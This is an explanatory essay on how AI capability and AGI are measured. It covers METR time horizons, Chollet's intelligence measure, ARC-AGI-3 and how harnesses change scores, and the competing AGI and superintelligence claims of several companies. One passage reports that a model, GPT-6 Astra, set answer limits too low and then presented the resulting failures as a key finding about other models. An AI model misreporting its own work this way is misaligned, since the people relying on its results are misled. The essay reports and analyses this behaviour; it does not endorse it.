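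The test is small and covers only one organisation, whose staff specialise in studying AI. It is also stricter than an ordinary workplace in one way, because a new employee could ask a colleague a question or revise a first draft. Hong and colleagues have already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, models will keep failing the tasks that remain, however much of the original job they have taken over.

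### Time horizons

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, in terms of how long the same task takes a person. It introduced the method in 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the main steps:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do each task, and average the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, use an expert's estimate.
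2. Have the agent attempt each task several times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, when they succeed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours, measured on a new set of harder tasks.

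Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and horizons shrink quickly when we ask for more reliability. Huxiu gives a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of only 70 minutes. (It presents these as figures for GPT-6, though 12 hours is also METR's estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.) METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

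where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Huxiu's two figures imply that β is about 0.6, and the curve then gives these horizons:

| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last three rows extend the curve well beyond the figures Huxiu gives. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But it expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. If the 99 per cent horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would take more than two years to get from 20 seconds to an hour.

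Even the 50 per cent figures are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR's older task set had few long tasks and often relied on guesses about how long tasks take people. The newer set includes much longer tasks, which should reduce the uncertainty. METR (2026) also found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

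These tasks leave out a lot of economically valuable work, which is a bigger problem for anyone applying OpenAI's definition. Most of them involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task might take much less for someone who already knew the project. The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answers. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

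Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons like these with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. He finds that the benchmark-based estimates at 80 per cent success are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. He obtained those estimates by converting models' scores on the Epoch index into horizons, so part of the difference may come from the conversion. Still, the direction of the difference fits METR's finding about messy work.

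### Missing abilities or low reliability?

An agent that fails half its tasks might have an even chance of completing each one, in which case it has the ability but is unreliable, and trying again will often help. Or it might always complete half of them and never the rest, because it lacks something the rest require, and trying those again is useless.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it has an even chance of solving each task in that last group, it would solve half of all the tasks on a single attempt. With three attempts and a perfect way to pick out a correct answer, it would solve 62.5 per cent, and no number of attempts would take it past two thirds. Low reliability therefore explains only some of GPT-5's failures, even on well-defined tasks.

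The failures in freelance work were also mixed. Some, such as forgetting to include a file, look like unreliability, while others, such as poor design, look more like a missing skill. According to figures cited by a commenter on Hong and colleagues' post, 45.6 per cent of the 2025 agents' failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7 per cent involved incomplete or malformed files.

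On open-ended work, the remaining failures look mostly like poor judgement. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful; models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mollick likewise says that the gaps in Claude Fable 5.2's abilities are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

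One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to use for choosing a research question than for problems a computer can check. It may take months to find out whether a research question was a good choice. The lack of continual learning may also explain some of what looks like poor judgement.

Repeated attempts help less when a model's weakness is judgement, because someone has to recognise the best attempt. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so they can't yet be trusted to choose. But judgement seems to be a matter of degree. Claude Fable 5.1 met 65 per cent of Epoch AI's requirements in October, and its successor met 82 per cent in November.

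For an employer, either kind of failure means paying someone to check the work. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project. An AI attempt costs $10, checking it costs $40, and the client hires the freelancer whenever the AI fails. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the average cost is 10 + 40 + 0.587 × 200, or about $167, so the client saves only about a sixth of the freelancer's fee. If checking costs $90, hiring the freelancer from the start is cheaper. With checking at $40 and a success rate of 90 per cent, the average cost falls to $70. It would get close to $10 only if the AI were so reliable that the client could stop checking its work, and at that point the AI would clearly count as "highly autonomous".

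## GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that AGI has arrived

Tests of paid work measure what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can give a system skill at any single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because its engineers supplied the skill. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

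### Skill per unit of experience

For each task, Chollet's formula is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks, each weighted by how much we value it. Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts practising. Experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. Chollet measures both as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, the same kind of length that Legg and Hutter use for complexity.

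Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program still missing after we combine what the system knew at the start with the simplest program that gets everything right during practice. In Chollet's example, a system learns to label points on a line. During practice, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the test, where −0.1 is also true. A program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but it is longer, and the extra length doesn't help during practice. If the simplest rule from practice is enough to pass the test, the task has no generalisation difficulty and adds nothing to the score.

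Here are three invented learners that reach the same skill at the same game:

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Well prepared | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner has to see everything twice. The well-prepared learner needs the least practice but gets the lowest score, because it started with most of the answer. By this measure, the huge amount of text an LLM was trained on lowers its score whenever that text is relevant to the task.

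The formula has some of the same problems as the Legg–Hutter measure. Nobody can compute the lengths of the shortest programs, and someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each is worth. Chollet calls these values subjective and doesn't present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. For example, an elderly judge may learn slowly and still reason about the law better than a quick student.

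### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet couldn't calculate his formula, so he built a test meant to hold priors and experience constant. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles use no words or symbols. Solving them requires only knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things act with a purpose, and how to compare small numbers. Every puzzle is different, and some are secret, so developers can't prepare their systems for those.

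The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI for five years. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while LLMs did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began reasoning step by step. The harder ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the best models now score above 95 per cent on it. Some of that progress may come from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number-to-colour key, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the key.

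In 2019 Chollet had already suggested a better format, in which the test-taker would interact with each task and be scored on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, works roughly this way. Each of its 135 environments is a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

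The score for a completed level is

(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the median number among the people who finished that level. If *h* is 10, an AI that also takes 10 actions gets full marks, one that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5. An AI that matches the median on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 per cent. Only actions count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between them.

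ARC Prize (2026) announced at the test's launch that humans score 100 per cent and the most advanced AI models 0.26 per cent. The human figure isn't a typical person's score. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and considered it for the test if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The median in the formula also leaves out everyone who gave up on the level, so on hard levels the AI has to match a more select group.

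### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Huxiu reports that about a week earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company wasn't quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he would call AGI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said OpenAI was 80 per cent of the way to AGI.

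Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang credited Astra's training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. TechSpot (2026) notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year and suspects he was trying to sell more chips.

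Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to ask what he meant, though it doesn't make him wrong. In 2024, according to another Huxiu article, he predicted that AI would reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing almost any exam written for people, which can be tested. But the AGI Society, a research association, found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement in September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing for proposing a test instead of trying to answer the ill-defined question of whether a machine is intelligent. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a model that completes about a fifth of freelance projects to a professional standard is a long way from that.

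### One model, two scores

Supporters of the claim could point to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation published scores for the same model in two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before each reply:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
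| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in what they let Astra retain. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent, so longer thinking before each move can't be the main explanation for the gain.

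OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 pictures. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, the model scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and wrote only a sixth as much.

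The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to discount the higher score. The Foundation had at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores, because an engineer who knows the games can put that knowledge into the software. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game but left it at 0 in another, so these results partly measure the engineers' work.

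This objection is much weaker for the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games and uses the same memory features as OpenAI's ordinary products. A person tested under the same conditions as GPT-5.6 Sol would forget their reasoning after every move and have to rely on brief notes, which the human testers didn't have to do. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. But testing the system that people actually use is a better way to find out whether an AI system can learn a new game as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize now reports both scores, although it thinks a future AGI should be able to pass in the standard harness too.

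Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates how fast AI improved. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-5.6 7.78 per cent in July with the standard harness and GPT-6 99.95 per cent in September with the adapter. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, which is still a very large improvement. Even Astra's lower score is probably better than an average person would manage, since the average tester got about 48 per cent on the public games and Astra was tested on harder ones.

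### Fewer moves than the median person

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected AI to remain less efficient even after it could solve the games.

The replays show that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording which cell to click to turn or shorten a part and what order to make the changes in. In a separate experiment, where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards. Separate programs found routes, handled combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Huxiu notes that Astra discards its notation when a game ends, so it can't build on it in the next. A person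 who had played fifty of these games would presumably get better at working out new ones. Astra can learn quickly within a game, but this isn't the continual learning that LLMs lack.

The result also doesn't account for priors, which are half of the denominator in Chollet's formula. Counting actions measures only the other half, experience. In 2019 Chollet recommended against using such a test on AI systems that know more than the test assumes, and Astra, like other LLMs, has learned from an enormous amount of text. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to the denominator, and the Foundation's designers tried to make every game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the test. But we can't tell from the score how much Astra worked out for itself and how much it recognised from its training. The human testers had a similar advantage, since many people have played video games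 for years.

Researchers also disagree about which ability the test measures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception is not what holds the leading models back, since they can solve some games from the same grids of numbers when given the right harness.

Astra was efficient only in the number of actions it took. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's paper mentions efficiency in computing, time and energy as alternatives to his own measure, and a ranking based on any of these could be different.

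ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that couldn't learn simple games that members of the public could work out in minutes clearly didn't meet that definition. Passing the test removes this evidence against AGI, but it is less informative than failing, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It leaves open whether Astra can learn to run a shop or calm an angry customer.

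Other models soon caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, without stating which harness each had used. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer rank the leading models, but it still separates them from smaller ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says it is exploring how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Few people could pass such a test, so it would no longer measure the gap between AI and ordinary human ability.

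### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, as did Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks in *Nature* in 2026. Agüera y Arcas gives his reasons in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, and regards the first LLMs as general but not very good. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. People with brain damage can lose language and still play chess or do mathematics, but he thinks LLMs have no such separation between language and reasoning.

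Agüera y Arcas's argument fits the word "general" well, but it also makes the arrival of AGI much less important. If the unreliable chatbots of 2023 were AGI, a company that announces AGI has told us almost nothing about whether its system can do anyone's job. He suspects that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how LLMs learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. It would be more compact than a person and would have read less, yet it would learn and reason better. His objection to the amount of training data is close to Chollet's view, and Astra's efficiency at the games doesn't refute it, because Astra had already been trained on text. But a system that learned better than people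 from less reading would already be superhuman, so Bach's standard is reasonable for an ideal learner but too high for AI meant to match people.

Goertzel has tried Astra and says that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is hardly evidence against Astra being AGI, since a machine that could do whatever an accomplished researcher does, and faster, would be at least human-level. His complaint about creativity is more serious and fits Epoch AI's finding that models tend to reuse existing ideas in research. But it needs a definite test of creativity, because many people with ordinary general intelligence never have a strikingly original idea.

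The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected mainly to the missing definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huxiu argues that the dispute itself shows AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would end it. That doesn't follow, because people can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, just as two people can know a man's exact height and disagree about whether he is tall.

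### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society assessed Astra against many proposed tests of AGI, from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, to Wozniak's coffee test and measures of robotics, driving and scientific discovery. It concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Astra had not been tested directly on some of these abilities. The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain.

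Astra's results on other tests were uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6 per cent on a test of using a computer, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which resembles office work. The society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations came from a more capable internal model, while Astra formalised and verified the proof. A company's systems might together have every ability on a given list without any single system having them all.

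The society's comparison also includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, set out for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. This standard is more definite than most because it has a list of tasks, equal weights and a pass mark. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or picking up a new video game within hours. Others call for a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery.

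Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and the scoring supports this. A system must pass eight tasks, but one that fails at the book, the screenplay and the discovery can pass at most seven. It therefore needs at least one prize-worthy achievement, and hardly any human would qualify. Marcus also helped write the definition behind the AGI score, which requires only that a system match a well-educated adult, so the same system could be an AGI under one standard he has supported but not under the other.

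## Companies aiming straight at superintelligence, and whether AGI can be skipped

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded a company in 2024 to build only superintelligence. In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Meta and Microsoft announced their own superintelligence projects later that year. In September 2026, reporters were still asking OpenAI whether AGI had arrived.

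### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight shot means building superintelligence as the first product, which the company says protects its research from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. But its mission statement contains no definition of superintelligence or test for it. SSI needs a definition more than other AI companies do, because they can show investors their sales while they work towards a distant goal, and SSI has promised only superintelligence.

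Sutskever came closer to a definition in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared the system he wants to build to a superintelligent 15-year-old, a great student who doesn't know much yet. People would send it to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes.

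Bostrom's definition concerns performance, and a brilliant 15-year-old with no medical training performs worse than any doctor. SSI could therefore release a superintelligence in Sutskever's sense that wasn't yet one in Bostrom's. A test for Sutskever's kind would have to measure how quickly the system learns, as Chollet's measure does, using jobs that nobody had prepared it for.

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He likes staying out of what he calls the rat race, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time, and because people may need to see powerful AI at work, not just read about it, to understand it. He added that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, so the only question is what to release first.

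SSI had nothing to sell but still had to pay for its experiments. It had raised $3 billion by then, and Sutskever argued that this was more than it seemed next to competitors' budgets. Competitors spend much of their money on running models for customers and on sales staff, and split the rest among many projects. He also argued that testing new ideas has taken little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current era of AI in 2012, used two graphics processors. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind LLMs, used more than 64. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

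In July 2026 SSI was still describing itself as a straight-shot lab. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after getting a rare look at its research, and that NVIDIA chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total and that one investor expected its first language model within days. Globes also collected rumours that the model could update its weights while reading a document, which would be a form of continual learning. Sutskever said nothing, and no launch had been reported by early December. If SSI releases a language model that isn't a superintelligence, it will have abandoned its straight-shot plan.

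### Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's aim in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*. He promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them achieve their own goals, create things and be better friends. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Zuckerberg explained who would control the system and what it would be for, but not how capable it would have to be, and an assistant can help people achieve their goals without being better than anyone at anything.

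The products that followed include an agent called Muse and a family of models with the same name. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The sign-ups are good evidence that people want a personal AI, but not that Muse is a superintelligence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the standard version of Meta's Muse Wonder model a score of 44 on its index of benchmark results, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

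### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Fortune (2025) reports that until late 2025, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. After those limits ended, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set up a superintelligence team.

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as AI that matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond that. But he doesn't want to build an unlimited superintelligence, because he has never met anyone who could explain how to keep one safe. His "humanist superintelligence" would be a series of systems for particular fields, with limits on how far they can act on their own. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum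 capability. Elsewhere Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". This is a definition of safe AI and, apart from the word "advanced", doesn't specify a level of ability.

Microsoft's medical work is much more specific. Its system MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of a set of diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20 per cent and ordered more expensive tests. This answers all five questions. The tasks are published cases, each counts equally, the comparison group is practising doctors, the margin is about 65 points, and other researchers could repeat the test. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI, according to Microsoft's paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The journal also chooses unusually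 difficult cases, so the result doesn't show how well the system would diagnose ordinary patients, who mostly have minor illnesses such as colds.

Suleyman's standard for "medical superintelligence" is lower than the name suggests. He expects expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, along with skill at planning and prediction in clinics. On DeepMind's scale, "expert" is two levels below "superhuman". Microsoft AI was still using the term a year later, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

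By then much of the team's work looked like any other AI company's. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reports that Ali Farhadi, who now leads the team, wants to build Microsoft's own frontier models, tune them for specific industries and make the company self-sufficient. Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models in September (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026) and introduced seven more models in November (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). Microsoft can check whether it has become self-sufficient by counting the products that still rely on other companies' models, but it could reach that goal without building anything superhuman.

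### Altman's test

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. That September, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems "on the path to deploying superintelligence", as Robotics and Automation News reports. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion. The companies were far less specific about what they meant by superintelligence than about how much power the systems would use.

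Altman suggested a definition on the *Big Technology Podcast* in December 2025. A superintelligence would be better than any person, even one with AI to help, at being president of the United States, running a major company or running a very large scientific lab. He was thinking of chess, where a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone for some years after computers started beating champions, but eventually the person only made the computer's play worse.

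Comparing the system with people who have AI improves on Bostrom's definition, which doesn't specify what tools the humans may use. It also gives a practical test in any field with a score. For example, a hospital could give 100 cases to an AI alone and the same cases to doctors who can consult it. If the AI diagnoses 85 correctly and the doctors diagnose 90, the doctors are still contributing something, so the AI fails. If the doctors get only 80, because they sometimes overrule a correct diagnosis, the AI passes. Altman's own examples are much harder to test, since people don't agree on how to score a presidency.

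Altman had proposed a different test for AGI three months earlier, in a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch. They agreed that a model would count as AGI if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. No person has done this, so Altman's test for AGI might be harder to pass than his test for superintelligence.

### The four aims compared

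| | SSI | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Learning any job | Whatever the user wants to do | Chosen fields, such as medicine | Three very senior jobs |
| **Weights** | None given | Up to the user | None given | None given |
| **Compared with** | A person learning the job | Nobody specified | Specialists in the field | Any person, with AI to help |
| **Margin** | None given | None given | Expert level, in medicine | Any lead |
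| **Test** | None | None | Diagnostic puzzles | None that anyone could run |

All four goals are called superintelligence, but they are different. A system that learns quickly could meet SSI's standard before learning any medicine, and a diagnostic system could meet Microsoft's without being able to run a company.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe AI companies' definitions of AGI as political instruments that draw attention to certain abilities and justify the companies' business models. The companies' definitions of superintelligence fit the same pattern. Meta, which sells advertising to reach individual users, wants to build a personal superintelligence, while Microsoft, which sells to organisations, wants one that is specialised and easy to control. A definition can serve a company's interests and still be clear, as Microsoft's puzzles show. But if a company could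 change what it sells and keep the same word for its goal, that is a sign that the word is unclear.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more testable goal, which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This goal specifies the tasks, the weights and the test, but running the test would require deceiving many employers.

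### The case that AGI comes first

Critics of the straight shot argue that it leaves out a necessary step:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds people at almost all kinds of thinking, so it must at least match them at almost all kinds of thinking.
2. Today's LLMs fall short of people at some important kinds, such as lasting learning and judgement.
3. Developers therefore have to supply what is missing before they can have a superintelligence.
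4. A system with nothing important missing would be an AGI.
5. So nobody can get from LLMs to superintelligence without reaching AGI first.

The first step doesn't apply to Microsoft's plan, because a medical superintelligence need not match people at anything except medicine. It applies to Sutskever's plan only if we count abilities that the system could learn later. For superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the first step is true by definition if we apply the same standard to both terms. But Suleyman's definition of AGI requires AI to match people at *all* tasks, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires it to far exceed them in only *virtually all* domains. Under these definitions, a system far better than people at everything except one kind of task could be a superintelligence without being an AGI.

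The argument also doesn't show how long developers will have a system that matches people without greatly exceeding them. They could pass through that stage without noticing, just as a driver accelerating from rest to 200 kilometres an hour has to pass 100 but may not notice when.

### Do models learn too poorly?

Sutskever runs the company most committed to skipping AGI as a product, but he is also one of the best sources for the critics' second step. He told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. They do very well on difficult tests but fail at simple things. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

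He explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more extreme, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. He also suspects that researchers design training tasks with well-known benchmarks in mind, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

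Models also need far more data than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on as much text as a child might encounter, estimate that a 13-year-old has met fewer than 100 million words. Llama 3's total is about a hundred thousand times larger. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, but also how much more reliably teenagers use what they know.

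Sutskever accepts that people may learn tasks involving sight and movement quickly mainly because evolution prepared them. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they have excellent vision, and he thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. But nobody's distant ancestors wrote software or proved theorems, so he concludes that people must also have a better general method of learning. The argument is suggestive, but mathematics is an odd example of something people learn easily, since most take years of lessons and still make mistakes. Sutskever says he has ideas about how this method works but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess that part of his case.

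Sutskever does describe one ingredient, a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. In reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone scores its answer, and it learns nothing until then. People can often tell much earlier that something is going wrong, as a chess player can after losing a piece. Sutskever suspects that emotions provide people with a value function. He mentions a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. However, Sutskever thinks a model could learn everything without a value function that it could learn with one, only more slowly. A good value function might therefore save a lot of computing power without adding an ability that models lack.

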